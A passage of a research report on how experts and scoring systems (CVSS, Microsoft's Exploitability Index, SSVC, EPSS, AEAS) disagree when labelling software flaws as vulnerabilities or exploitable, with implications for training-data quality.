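On BigVul, the agent agreed with Risse and colleagues on 71 of 92 functions, a kappa of 0.55, which is the same as between the two human teams. In 17 of the 21 disagreements, the agent had triggered a defect in a function that Risse and colleagues called secure. Both may be right, because Zhang and Chen count any real defect that they can trace to the function, even if it isn't the one in the CVE report, while Risse and colleagues wanted the source of a security vulnerability. For ten of the 17, Risse and colleagues had decided that the commit wasn't a security fix. Triggering a defect shows that it exists,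 but someone still has to decide whether it is a vulnerability or an ordinary bug.

### "Just a bug"

The maintainers of curl, a data transfer tool with an estimated thirty billion installations, constantly have to decide whether a reported flaw is a vulnerability. In April 2026 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Almost all of them involved AI, and the maintainers were confirming 15–16% as vulnerabilities. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, a post from that November, Stenberg wrote that about 43% of 2026 reports had turned out to be "just a bug". The two figures cover slightly different periods, but together they suggest that for every confirmed vulnerability, reporters mistook nearly three ordinary bugs for vulnerabilities.

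The November post covers a batch of 45 claimed vulnerabilities from a scanning service run by Anthropic. The maintainers went through all of them:

| Maintainers' verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Backwards: the proposed fix would have created the vulnerability | 1 |

The maintainers agreed that something needed fixing in 41 of the scanner's 45 reports. But a dataset built from this batch would have 45 vulnerable examples if it used the scanner's labels and five if it used the maintainers'. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg writes that AI is great at finding bugs but still weak at understanding security context. Stenberg acknowledges that human reporters also misjudge which bugs are vulnerabilities.

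curl's own line is really a cut-off on a severity scale. The maintainers tag a report "none" if it carries no security risk or if the risk is too small to count as low severity. During 2026 they decided to raise the bar for "low" gradually, so a flaw that earned a CVE in the spring might be just a bug by November. Stenberg notes that this shift partly explains the low confirmation rate for the scanner's batch.

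Stenberg wants to turn down more reports of problems that don't affect any actual users. Many of the new findings depend on combinations of options that no real application is likely to use. Others fail every time, so a developer would notice the problem immediately. He wants the change partly because the maintainers are overwhelmed. Each report takes hours or days to assess, and by May they were getting more than one a day, according to a post by Stenberg that Simon Willison's link blog quoted on 26 May 2026. But the maintainers can't dismiss every minor vulnerability, because the CVE program has an appeals process, and if they refuse to issue an identifier for a real vulnerability, somebody else will issue one.

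Even a single expert can judge the same flaw differently at different times. In the *Daniel's week* email of 18 April 2026, Stenberg reported confirming a seventh vulnerability for the next release and then retracting it as just a bug. This is one case, so we can't infer from it how often maintainers change their minds.

A week earlier, in the *Daniel's week* email of 11 April 2026, Stenberg wrote that unclear documentation was the underlying issue in several recent reports. Developers who use a library like curl rely on its documentation to learn what they have to check before calling a function. If `slice_size` is documented as requiring at least one slice, the mistake is in `split_from_file`. If the documentation doesn't cover this, experts can reasonably disagree about which function has the flaw.

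## How experts rate severity

curl's cut-off between "low" and "none" is a point on a severity scale. The most detailed study of how consistently professionals use such a scale is the survey by Wunder and colleagues, which supplied several examples earlier in this report.

In the winter of 2020–21, Wunder and colleagues had 196 people who use CVSS at work each rate four security issues under version 3.1, based on descriptions a few sentences long. Of these, 97 rated one set of four issues and 99 rated another. The researchers chose common flaws that experienced raters had told them cause arguments, so people may agree more on an average flaw.

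Six of the issues are vulnerabilities. Two are cross-site scripting flaws in Open edX, a platform for online courses. One is reflected, meaning the victim has to click a link that carries the attacker's script. The other is stored, meaning the attacker leaves the script on the site and it runs for anyone who opens the page. The other vulnerabilities are an SQL injection that only a logged-in administrator can carry out, memory errors in Acrobat and Chrome that a malformed image can trigger, and banking apps that don't check a server's certificate, which lets an attacker intercept their traffic. The remaining two issues are missing safeguards. A server reveals its software version, and a router's cookie lacks the HTTPOnly flag, which would stop scripts from reading it.

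*CVSS – Main Survey – Results*, a data file that Wunder and colleagues released, gives the number of raters whose answers produced each severity band:

| Issue | Published score | None | Low | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflected scripting | 6.1 (medium) | 3 | 3 | 49 | 31 | 11 |
| Stored scripting | 5.4 (medium) | 1 | 3 | 44 | 37 | 12 |
| SQL injection | 7.2 (high) | 0 | 0 | 25 | 52 | 20 |
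| Server version revealed | 5.3 (medium) | 9 | 6 | 68 | 11 | 3 |
| Acrobat | 7.8 (high) | 0 | 2 | 25 | 65 | 7 |
| Chrome | 8.8 (high) | 3 | 2 | 21 | 64 | 9 |
| Banking apps | 7.4 (high) | 0 | 4 | 44 | 41 | 10 |
| Missing cookie flag | 6.1 (medium) | 7 | 18 | 46 | 26 | 2 |

The published scores come from the NVD, except those for Acrobat and Chrome, which come from FIRST's examples. By these counts, two raters picked at random put an issue in the same band 41% of the time on average. Agreement ranges from 32% for the cookie flag to 51% for the server version.

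Excluding the missing safeguards, 46% of the ratings were in a different band from the published score. An older survey found similar disagreement. According to Wunder and colleagues, *An expert-based investigation of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (Holm and Afridi, 2015) surveyed 384 people, who each rated ten NVD vulnerabilities, seven of them chosen at random, under version 2. Of those ratings, 38% differed in severity from the NVD's. The NVD's bands for version 2 stopped at "high", which leaves less room for disagreement. Counting high and critical as one band lowers the newer survey's figure to 39%. The close match is partly luck, since the surveys used different flaws and versions, but it suggests that this much disagreement isn't limited to flaws chosen for being contentious.

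### Attack vector, user interaction and scope

Wunder and colleagues concentrated on three metrics and worked out the right answers from FIRST's examples:

| Metric | Flaw | Official answer | Raters who gave it | Finn's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | Chrome | Network | 70 of 99 | 0.33 |
| Attack Vector | Acrobat | Local | 59 of 99 | 0.21 |
| Attack Vector | Banking apps | Network | 66 of 99 | 0.75 |
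| User Interaction | Reflected scripting | Required | 73 of 97 | 0.25 |
| User Interaction | Stored scripting | Required | 57 of 97 | 0.02 |
| Scope | Reflected scripting | Changed | 38 of 97 | 0.04 |
| Scope | Stored scripting | Changed | 38 of 97 | 0.04 |
| Scope | SQL injection | Unchanged | 63 of 97 | 0.08 |
| Scope | Acrobat | Unchanged | 60 of 99 | 0.04 |
| Scope | Chrome | Unchanged | 62 of 99 | 0.05 |

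Overall, 60% of the answers were right. Most of the questions had only two options, so random guessing would get about half of those right.

The Acrobat and Chrome flaws look almost the same, since in both a malformed image inside a PDF corrupts the program's memory. FIRST nevertheless wants raters to answer differently. In its user guide, it tells them to choose "local" when one program receives the file over the network and passes it to another program that contains the flaw. That fits a PDF that arrives by email and opens in Acrobat, whereas Chrome fetches files from the network itself. But in its examples, FIRST also recommends "network" if the victim could load the file either over the network or from local media, which is true of most PDFs. Seventy raters chose "network" for Chrome, but only 39 did for Acrobat, so at least 31 people answered differently for the two flaws.

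Raters disagreed about what counts as interaction in a stored cross-site scripting attack. The victim doesn't have to click on anything unusual, and 40 of the 97 raters concluded that the attack needs no interaction. FIRST, however, counts the visit to the page as interaction.

Scope is the worst of the three metrics. One participant wrote that asking ten people about it gets you "10 coin tosses". Cross-site scripting changes scope because the flaw is in the website but the harm happens in the visitor's browser. Only 39% of raters chose "changed" for the two scripting flaws, and 35–39% chose it for the three flaws where it is wrong, so a "changed" answer from one of these raters is almost no evidence about the flaw.

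Wunder and colleagues focused on these metrics partly because the answers depend relatively little on details that a short description leaves out. Raters were just as divided on some other metrics. For Chrome, 43 chose low attack complexity, which is FIRST's answer, and 56 chose high. For reflected scripting, 35 rated the loss of confidentiality high, 48 low and 14 none.

More context would probably help with those answers, but raters made some mistakes even when the description contained the answer. The description of the SQL injection specifies "valid administrative credentials", yet 20 of 97 raters recorded that the attacker needs low privileges or none.

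The raters' own complaints match these counts. In a second round with 59 of the participants, 39 agreed that scope often leads to problems and discussions, the most for any metric, according to the results file, *CVSS – Follow-up Survey – Questionnaire*. The count was 32 for availability, 30 for confidentiality, and 29 each for integrity and attack complexity, compared with 18 for attack vector and 16 for user interaction.

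### How one answer changes the score

The reflected scripting flaw shows what a single disputed answer can do. The NVD's answers are a network attack (0.85), low complexity (0.77), no privileges (0.85), required user interaction (0.62), changed scope, low impact on confidentiality and integrity (0.22 each) and no impact on availability. The score follows in three steps:

- Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.835
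- Impact = 7.52 × (0.3916 − 0.029) = 2.727, where 0.3916 is 1 − 0.78 × 0.78. (The formula for changed scope also subtracts a term that is negligible here.)
- Base score = 1.08 × (2.835 + 2.727) = 6.007, which rounds up to 6.1

A rater who thinks no interaction is necessary replaces 0.62 with 0.85. Exploitability rises to 3.887 and the score to 7.143, which rounds up to 7.2. This one answer, which 24 of the 97 raters gave, moves the flaw from medium to high.

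The same arithmetic works for the other disputes. Each row below starts from the published answers and changes one of them:

| Flaw | Changed answer | Raters who gave it | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflected scripting | No user interaction | 24 of 97 | 6.1 (medium) | 7.2 (high) |
| Reflected scripting | High confidentiality impact | 35 of 97 | 6.1 (medium) | 8.2 (high) |
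| Stored scripting | No user interaction | 40 of 97 | 5.4 (medium) | 6.4 (medium) |
| SQL injection | Changed scope | 34 of 97 | 7.2 (high) | 9.1 (critical) |
| Acrobat | Network attack | 39 of 99 | 7.8 (high) | 8.8 (high) |
| Chrome | High attack complexity | 56 of 99 | 8.8 (high) | 7.5 (high) |

How much a disagreement affects a flaw's severity depends on the flaw's starting score. Raters disagreed more about user interaction for stored cross-site scripting than for reflected cross-site scripting, but changing the user interaction rating for a stored flaw leaves it in the medium band.

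The formula itself contributes much less to the problem. Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022) compared its scores with the opinions of the experts who maintain CVSS and found an average gap of 0.13 points and a maximum of 0.40, whereas every change in the table moves the score by at least a full point.

### Ratings of missing safeguards

A missing cookie flag doesn't let anyone attack the router on its own, but it makes an attack easier if the router also has a cross-site scripting flaw. Under the CVSS specification, an issue that causes no damage has a severity of "none", but only seven of 99 raters gave it that rating. The other ratings ranged from low to critical, which made this the least consistently rated issue in the survey. Nine of 97 raters gave the server that reveals its version a rating of "none".

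The NVD is no stricter. It gives the missing flag a 6.1, with the same eight answers as for the reflected scripting flaw, so it scores a missing defence as if the attack it defends against were possible.

Some raters started with the score they wanted and chose answers to reach it. One participant wanted a "low" score for a web server that revealed its version number, so they said the attack required physical access, which makes no sense for a web server. Another objected that "none" for confidentiality would bring the score to zero, which seemed too low. When people do this, the score may reflect their judgement reasonably well, but the individual answers don't, and a model trained to predict those answers would learn the errors.

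### The same raters nine months later

In autumn 2021, 59 of the participants each rated two of their original issues again, mixed with two that were new to them. Sixty-eight percent changed their severity rating for at least one issue, and 51 of the 118 repeat ratings were in a different severity band from the original.

The survey data make it possible to compare how often people agree with themselves and with each other:

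| Issue | Same band as their own earlier rating | Same band as another random rater |
|---|---|---|
| Stored scripting | 59% (19 of 32) | 36% |
| Server version revealed | 66% (21 of 32) | 51% |
| Acrobat | 56% (15 of 27) | 50% |
| Missing cookie flag | 44% (12 of 27) | 32% |

Experts agreed with their own earlier ratings more often than with other experts' ratings, so they do have some stable habits. But much of the apparent disagreement between experts also appears when the same expert repeats a rating. For Acrobat, the percentages for self-agreement and agreement with others are close, though the self-agreement figure comes from only 27 people and could be off by nearly 20 points.

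The changes had no clear direction, with 27 ratings going up and 24 going down. They also seem to be spread across many people rather than coming from a few careless ones. If everyone in a group had been equally likely to change a given rating, about 40 of the 59 people would have changed at least one, and about 40 did.

Memory probably didn't help much. Of the 31 people whose last issue was a repeat, only seven were sure, when asked, that they had seen it before. The 59 were volunteers, however, and may have been more interested in CVSS than the rest.

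### Experience and knowledge of the rules

Wunder and colleagues also tested how well the 196 participants knew the official rules, using seven multiple-choice questions. The average participant got about three right. These are five of the questions:

| Question | Official answer | Chose it | Most common wrong answer | Chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which outcome should the impact metrics assume? | The reasonable worst case | 65 | A realistic scenario | 121 |
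| What does Availability cover? | The component's performance and operation | 74 | Its performance, operation and data | 112 |
| What if the attack only works in a certain configuration? | Assume the system is already configured that way | 92 | Assume the attacker must prepare the system | 65 |
| What if the attack takes advanced knowledge? | Assume the attacker has it | 137 | Assume the attacker doesn't | 31 |
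| What if an ordinary user can do moderate damage and an administrator serious damage? | High privileges required | 29 | Low privileges required | 74 |

The availability question affects the score of the shop's function from the first section. If anyone can use the function to read, change and delete orders, and the attack also has a high impact on availability, it scores 9.8. If the shop stays up with its orders missing, the official reading counts that damage under integrity, and the score falls to 9.1. More than half of the participants would have counted the missing orders as lost availability too.

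The impact question may matter even more. A rater who imagines the worst case can disagree with one who imagines a typical case on all three impact metrics.

Years of experience with CVSS had no measurable effect on how many metrics survey participants rated correctly. Those who answered more of the rules questions correctly did better, as did those who said they use the official documents while rating. Everything the researchers measured about the participants, including their experience, training and opinions of CVSS, explained only about 12% of the differences in their accuracy. Only 12 participants had taken FIRST's course on version 3.1, so the survey provides little evidence about formal training.

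Knowledge made a clearer difference in an experiment reported in *Measuring the accuracy of software vulnerability assessments* (Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues, 2020). The researchers gave 30 vulnerability descriptions to 73 people: 35 computer science students with no security training, 19 students who had studied security, and 19 security professionals. None had rated flaws with CVSS version 3 before. They all attended the same introductory seminar and then had 90 minutes to rate the flaws. The researchers compared their answers with those of the expert group that designs CVSS.

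The professionals' odds of a wrong answer were 28% to 66% lower than the untrained students', depending on the metric. But the professionals clearly beat the security students only on user interaction. Among the 13 professionals who described their background, each extra year of experience cut the odds of error by 14% for user interaction and 20% for privileges required. Experience had no clear effect on the other five metrics tested.

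These results can be reconciled with the survey. The large effect in the experiment comes from comparing people who know security with people who don't, while everyone in the survey already used CVSS at work. The two studies also measured experience differently. Allodi and colleagues counted years in security, while Wunder and colleagues counted years with CVSS.

The choice of metrics also matters. Allodi and colleagues left out Scope because even the designers of CVSS had trouble identifying its correct value, but in the survey it made up half of the answers that counted towards a person's result. If nearly everyone guesses at Scope, experience can have little effect on that half. The survey also left out privileges required, the metric on which years of experience had the largest effect in the experiment. It marked only five answers per person, while the experiment marked up to 210.

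Basic security knowledge therefore seems to make ratings more accurate, but there is only weak evidence that additional years of experience help. A developer hiring raters could probably judge them better by a short test on the CVSS rules than by their CVs.

### Identical descriptions with different scores

Official databases provide another test of consistency, because some of their entries have word-for-word the same description. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *The Flaw Within*, searched 124,034 NVD entries and found 2,234 groups with identical text, covering 8,034 entries. In 528 of these groups, or 24%, the scores differed. The groups with differing scores contain 2,350 entries, about 1.9% of all those searched. (The paper also gives a figure of 4.4%, but according to its footnote this is the share of entries with a duplicated description, whatever their scores.)

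Some of these differences are mistakes in the ratings. Two Cisco scripting flaws share a description in which the attacker persuades a user to click on a crafted link. One is rated 5.4 and marked as requiring user interaction. The other is rated 4.3 and marked as requiring none, which contradicts the description.

In other cases the scores are right but the descriptions are wrong. Three flaws in HPE Data Protector, a backup program, are all described as "remote arbitrary code execution", with scores of 9.8, 7.5 and 5.5. Zhang and colleagues checked the original reports and found that only the first flaw fits that description. The second lets an attacker make the software unavailable, and the third requires access to the machine. They suspect that somebody copied the first description into the other two entries. A model that learns to predict scores from descriptions can't get all three right.

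Privileges required was the most common difference, appearing in 39% of the inconsistent groups, while Scope rarely differed. The survey participants, by contrast, disagreed about Scope on every flaw. The NVD's analysts may share a convention that the survey participants, who came from many companies, didn't have.

*The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) checks whether organisations that submit their own severity scores are consistent when vulnerabilities have identical descriptions. Oracle, which has many such vulnerabilities, scored them consistently. Many smaller organisations have too few for a reliable assessment.

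### Version 4.0 and other scoring systems

Version 4.0 changes two of the metrics that raters scored inconsistently in the survey. It splits required user interaction into passive and active, and its specification gives stored cross-site scripting as a typical passive case, which should settle the disagreement over how to rate it. It also drops Scope, but raters still have to decide where one system ends and another begins.

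There seems to be no survey of similar size on CVSS 4.0. In a study by Aviv and colleagues, eight people rated threats using that version's 11 base metrics and agreed well. However, they practised on two examples first, and their severity bands also depended on ten factors from outside CVSS.

*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compares CVSS with three other ways of ranking vulnerabilities: EPSS, which estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw; Microsoft's Exploitability Index; and SSVC, a decision tree for choosing how urgently to respond. According to *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026), the comparison used 600 vulnerabilities from Microsoft's monthly updates between April and July 2024. Cohen's kappa was between −0.01 and 0.03 for every pair of systems, so they agreed about as often as chance would predict.

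This disagreement is different from the one in the survey because severity, likelihood of attack and urgency are separate questions. The low kappas mean that a developer shouldn't treat a CVSS band and an SSVC category as two opinions about the same thing. They aren't evidence that the raters behind any of these systems are careless.

### Whether a rough rating is enough

Many practitioners know about these problems and still want to keep CVSS. In the survey, 169 of 196 participants agreed that scores depend on who calculates them, and 146 agreed that CVSS is useful for managing vulnerabilities. In the CyberScoop article *Infosec pros*, Sasha Romanosky, who helped create the system, said that it is imperfect but that nobody has come up with anything better in decades. On this view, CVSS gives a vendor in one country and a customer in another a shared rating to work with, such as "7.5, high",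 even if neither would defend the exact number. Jeff Williams of Contrast Security argued in the same article that a rough estimate is enough, and that spending weeks on precise numbers is "a fool's errand".

The data partly support this. For the survey's six vulnerabilities, two randomly chosen raters were within one band of each other 87% of the time. *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (2018), an earlier version of the paper by Allodi and colleagues, reports that participants rarely missed a metric by more than one step and that their overall severity scores were only slightly off. In practice, raters also tend to know more about a flaw than they could learn from a few sentences, and many have colleagues who check their scores.

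Whether a rough rating is enough depends on the user's cutoff. Allodi and colleagues point out that merchants that accept credit cards must fix any vulnerability with a base score above 4. That is close to the bottom of the medium band. Two raters in the survey agreed 93% of the time on whether one of the six vulnerabilities was at least medium, but almost every rating was medium or above, so a rater who never read the descriptions could have done just as well. The same raters agreed only 55% of the time on whether a vulnerability was above medium.

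## How experts judge exploitability

Exploitability is about whether an attack works, which raters mostly assume when they judge severity. People in security use the word "exploitability" in at least four ways.

CVE-2019-9042 is a flaw in the website software Sitemagic that lets a logged-in user upload a file and run it on the server. According to the NVD, this only works if the administrator hasn't set a filter on file types and some users are untrusted. *Evaluation of the Draft Trees*, a report from CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, describes a test in which analysts judged this flaw for an imaginary small business. Only the web designer and the IT administrator can log in to the business's site.

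| Meaning of "exploitable" | Label for this flaw |
|---|---|
| Exploitable in principle | Yes, if the filter is off |
| Exploitable by a given attacker | No for a stranger without an account, yes for someone with the designer's password |
| A working exploit exists | Apparently, since the NVD links to one |
| Attacks have been observed | Unclear |

The last label is unclear because the analysts' information sheet reported apparent "active exploitation" but cited only the link to the exploit. A published exploit doesn't show that anybody has used it in an attack. The analysts' most common answer was still "active".

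The definition of "exploitable" also affects how many vulnerabilities in a dataset get that label. Suciu, Nelson and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Exploitability*, collected about 103,000 vulnerabilities and found evidence of a working exploit for 32,093 of them, or 31%. They found reports of real attacks for 4,084, or about 4%.

### Microsoft's forecasts

Microsoft's experts have published forecasts in an Exploitability Index since October 2008. (The Exploitability Index in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* is not Microsoft's. It is an academic score, based on a neural network, with the same name.)

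When Microsoft (2008) announced the index, it was meant to predict whether somebody would release working exploit code. Microsoft now describes it as a forecast of exploitation itself, based on attack trends and the cost and reliability of an exploit, so ratings from 2008 and 2026 measure somewhat different things. The index now has four ratings: exploitation detected, more likely, less likely and unlikely.

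Microsoft's forecasts for the first month were right less than half the time, according to TahawulTech, but none of them was too low. Figures that ITBusiness.ca reported for the first half of 2009 make it possible to work out the following:

| Forecast | Flaws | Publicly exploited within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit likely | 41 | 11 |
| Exploit unreliable or unlikely | 46 | 0 |

Microsoft was right about 57 of the 87 flaws (66%). Predicting "no exploit" every time would have been right about 76 (87%) but would have missed all 11 exploited flaws. Microsoft put all 11 in its top category, which contained 41 flaws. Choosing 41 flaws at random would include all 11 about once in 9,000 tries, so the experts clearly had some idea which flaws attackers would use. They were much worse at estimating how many would be exploited, since 30 of the 41 were not.

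This may have been deliberate. In a review of the first month, Microsoft (2008) wrote that its main measure of success was to avoid rating a flaw too low, because that leaves customers at more risk than they realise. These experts used "likely" more as a warning than as a claim that the odds were above 50%, and a model trained on their labels would learn to be just as cautious.

Suciu and colleagues checked the index over a longer period, using 1,100 flaws in Microsoft products. At every rating cutoff they used, at most 45% of the flaws above it had a known working exploit within a year. The true figure may be higher, since some exploits never become public.

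Experts also miss important flaws. Suciu and colleagues note that initial expert advice on which patches to prioritize left out CVE-2017-0144, which the WannaCry and NotPetya worms later used to infect computers around the world.

The index also hides differences between product versions. Microsoft's *Exploitability Index Improvements Now Offer Additional Guidance* (2011) introduced separate ratings for the newest version of a product and for all older versions. Microsoft now publishes the highest rating across all versions, so a flaw that is "more likely" on Windows 7 and "less likely" on Windows 10 appears as "more likely". Microsoft also stops updating a rating after the first month, because most customers have decided by then whether to install the patch.

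### Agreement in the SSVC pilot

CERT/CC ran a pilot of SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization), the decision tree mentioned in the previous section. Six analysts each answered its questions about nine vulnerabilities twice, once as the software's supplier and once as an organisation that uses it. CERT/CC measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters:

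| What the analysts decided | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|
| State of exploitation (none, public proof of concept, active) | 0.81 |
| Technical impact | 0.68 |
| How exposed the system is | 0.48 |
| Impact on the organisation's mission | 0.15 |
| Impact on safety | 0.12 |
| Final result, as supplier | 0.23 |
| Final result, as user | 0.30 |

The analysts agreed well about exploitation, but they didn't have to forecast it. They all had the same information sheet describing the state of exploitation, and they only had to sort that description into one of three categories. The Sitemagic sheet shows that they could do this consistently and still choose a doubtful label.

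Agreement was probably higher because five of the six analysts had also designed the system, and because CERT/CC calculated the figures after a meeting at which analysts could change their answers. In earlier informal tests, CERT/CC found that disagreements about a result were often disagreements about the scenario.

The kappas for the final results are low partly because CERT/CC compared the analysts' whole paths through the tree. Two analysts who gave the same answer to three out of four questions counted as disagreeing completely. CERT/CC made about ten changes after the pilot, including dropping one question, but didn't repeat the test.

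SSVC labels already serve as an answer key for language models. *Prompting the Priorities* (Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) tested four models, all now outdated, on 384 vulnerabilities that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had labeled. All four tended to overestimate the risk. An answer key like this needs a date because new evidence of exploitation can appear at any time, as CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* points out. A model with information about a more recent exploit could be marked wrong for a correct answer.

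### Predicting attacks from data

EPSS, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, replaces the expert's forecast with a statistical one. CERT/CC's *EPSS → SSVC Intro* defines it as a daily estimate of the probability that somebody will observe exploitation activity within the next 30 days. A machine-learning model makes the estimate from data such as the vendor, the flaw's age, its CVSS metrics, online mentions and published exploit code. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) describes the third version, which was trained on 6.4 million observed exploit attempts.

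EPSS has kept improving. Its developers report in Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* that version 5, released in June 2026, scored 0.633, compared with 0.514 for version 4 on the same data. A random guess would score about 0.025 and a perfect model 1.

Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, compared version 4 with CVSS. They imagined an organisation that could examine only 5% of new vulnerabilities, chosen by their scores 30 days after publication. Then they counted how many of the chosen flaws CISA added to its catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) over the following 180 days:

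| Published | Later added to KEV | Caught by EPSS | Caught by CVSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| March–December 2025 | 40 | 16 | 5 |
| January–March 2026 | 11 | 3 | 4 |

A random 5% would catch about two of the 40. EPSS did much better in 2025, and the CVSS figure could not have exceeded nine however ties between equal scores were broken. The 2026 numbers are too small to show which system is better, and a different tie-breaking rule could have given CVSS anything from one to five.

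*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* is much more negative about EPSS. Before CISA listed them, only 19.9% of the 1,226 flaws then in KEV had reached an EPSS score of 0.5 in any monthly snapshot, and 22.4% had no score. The missing scores are a real gap, but the low scores are weaker evidence against EPSS, because a good forecaster of rare events seldom gives a probability as high as 50%. If 10,000 flaws each have a 1% chance of being attacked, attackers will use about 100 of them, even though the correct score for each was 0.01.

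EPSS scores and expert labels can differ widely for the same flaw. Risk Based Prioritization's *Microsoft Exploitability Index*, a community guide, reports that Microsoft labeled CVE-2023-36802, a flaw in a Windows component, "Exploitation Detected", while its EPSS score was 0.00054. Both could be right, because Microsoft knew of a past attack, while EPSS estimated the chance that its data sources would record one in the next 30 days.

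Even the number of attacked flaws varies by source. In *Introducing EPSS v4*, Empirical Security reports seeing around 12,000 vulnerabilities exploited every month, about ten times the size of the whole KEV catalogue in the study above. CISA lists a flaw in KEV only if there is clear guidance on how to deal with it, so the catalogue omits some attacked flaws.

EPSS can therefore serve as a benchmark for experts who forecast attacks, but it can't show that an expert was wrong to call a flaw exploitable in principle. An exploitable flaw may have no recorded attacks because attackers had easier targets or because nobody was watching the systems they attacked. EPSS also isn't independent of experts, since people supply the CVSS metrics it uses.

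EPSS also considers whether exploit code exists without checking that the code works, as *FORGE* (2026) points out, and often it doesn't. In *AEAS*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested 611 public exploits by hand and found that 314 achieved their purpose, 115 could only confirm that the flaw existed, and 182 failed.

### When nobody has found an exploit

A working exploit proves that a flaw is exploitable, but the lack of a known exploit is only weak evidence that it isn't, because someone may have written one and kept it secret, or may write one later. In a dataset of exploitability labels, most "yes" labels are therefore right, but an unknown share of the "no" labels are wrong.

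The share probably varies with the type of flaw. Suciu and colleagues give the example of Symantec, a security company whose data contains no Linux exploits because it had no Linux product. A model trained only on that data could learn to classify Linux flaws as safe.

To look for such biases, Suciu and colleagues tested 12 sources of exploit evidence against eight features (six common types of flaw, plus Windows and Linux). Every source covered at least four features unevenly. This doesn't prove bias, because even a complete record would be uneven if some types of flaw are easier to exploit. The Symantec example is more convincing because the reason for the gap is known.

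Their correction changes how much a model loses for disagreeing with a "no" label. Let p be the model's estimate that a flaw is exploitable, and let h be the probability that the record contains "no" for a flaw that is in fact exploitable. The record can contain "no" because the flaw isn't exploitable, which has probability 1 − p, or because it is exploitable but the evidence is missing, which has probability h × p. The total is 1 − (1 − h) × p. In training, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded label:

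- Standard penalty for a "no" label = −log(1 − p)
- Corrected penalty for a "no" label = −log(1 − (1 − h) × p)

Suppose the model assigns a 90% probability that an SQL injection flaw is exploitable, but the record says "no". The standard penalty is 2.30. Suciu and colleagues estimated h at 0.95 for SQL injection in their experiment. With that value, the penalty falls to 0.05, so the label does little to lower the model's estimate. For types of flaw with reliable records, h is 0 and the penalty stays at 2.30. The penalty for "yes" labels doesn't change.

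In that experiment, they took 21,849 vulnerabilities and relabeled every exploited flaw with a given feature as "not exploited" in the training data. Then they tested the model on the original labels. The table gives the model's precision, the share of flagged flaws that really had exploits, when it flagged 80% of the exploited flaws. With clean training labels, precision was 0.83.

| Type with its exploits hidden | Wrong "no" labels | Standard training | One h for all types | Separate h for the affected type |
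|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 14% | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| SQL injection | 20% | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Memory buffer errors | 14% | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

The damage from wrong labels depends on more than how many there are. Hiding the exploits for cross-site scripting did far more harm than hiding those for buffer errors, though both made the same share of "no" labels wrong. A likely reason is that the false labels for cross-site scripting reversed a strong pattern, since nearly all of those flaws in this dataset had exploits, compared with fewer than half of the buffer errors.

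Correcting with the same h for every flaw didn't help, even though Suciu and colleagues gave that method the true overall error rate. The separate correction worked with rough estimates, each based on only 4 to 51 correctly labeled flaws. For Windows flaws, they estimated 0.87 when the actual figure was 0.35, and precision still returned to 0.83.

To use this method, a developer must know which types of flaw have poor records and have a small sample with better labels. Suciu and colleagues left the noise correction out of their main evaluation. Their model reached 86% precision in that evaluation, compared with 49% for the next best, while catching 60% of the exploited flaws. The result therefore shows the value of their other data, such as the code of published proofs of concept.

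### What experts thought of AEAS

AEAS is a system that uses a language model to read public exploit code and estimate how usable it is. Shen and colleagues asked six security professionals to review its scores for 150 vulnerabilities, alongside the scores from CVSS and EPSS. The experts didn't know which system had produced which score, and marked each one as a match with their own view, too high or too low:

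| System | Match | Too high | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEAS | 91.3% | 6.0% | 2.7% |
| CVSS | 53.3% | 46.0% | 0.7% |
| EPSS | 45.3% | 53.3% | 1.3% |

Six experts each reviewed a different 25 of the 150 vulnerabilities, so the study can't show whether they would have agreed with each other. They also saw the scores before giving an opinion, which may have made them more willing to accept a plausible one.

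The experts seem to have judged how useful an exploit would be to an attacker, which is what AEAS is designed to measure. Its weights come from a survey of experienced penetration testers, who attack systems with the owner's permission. The six reviewers hadn't worked on AEAS, but they came from the institution that collaborated on the study and may have shared the testers' views. The 91% therefore shows that AEAS reflects how such people judge exploits, but not that attackers judge them the same way.

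AEAS also gives a low default score to a flaw with no public exploit, so missing evidence counts as evidence of safety. The reviewers caught this problem with CVE-2017-3506, which AEAS had rated too low because it had failed to download the existing reliable exploits.

### Labels that expire

Some exploitability labels depend on how skilled attackers are. Microsoft labels a flaw "less likely" to be exploited if an exploit would require expertise or sophisticated timing, or would produce varied results. A flaw can lose that label without any change to its code if better tools make the exploit easier to write or more reliable.

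CVE-2023-6702 is a flaw in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The publicly known exploits for it worked only some of the time. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview wrote one that works almost every time. The model used a plan that Seunghyun Lee, who helped create the benchmark in the test, had once discussed with the person who wrote an earlier exploit. The two had "quickly dismissed" it as too complex.

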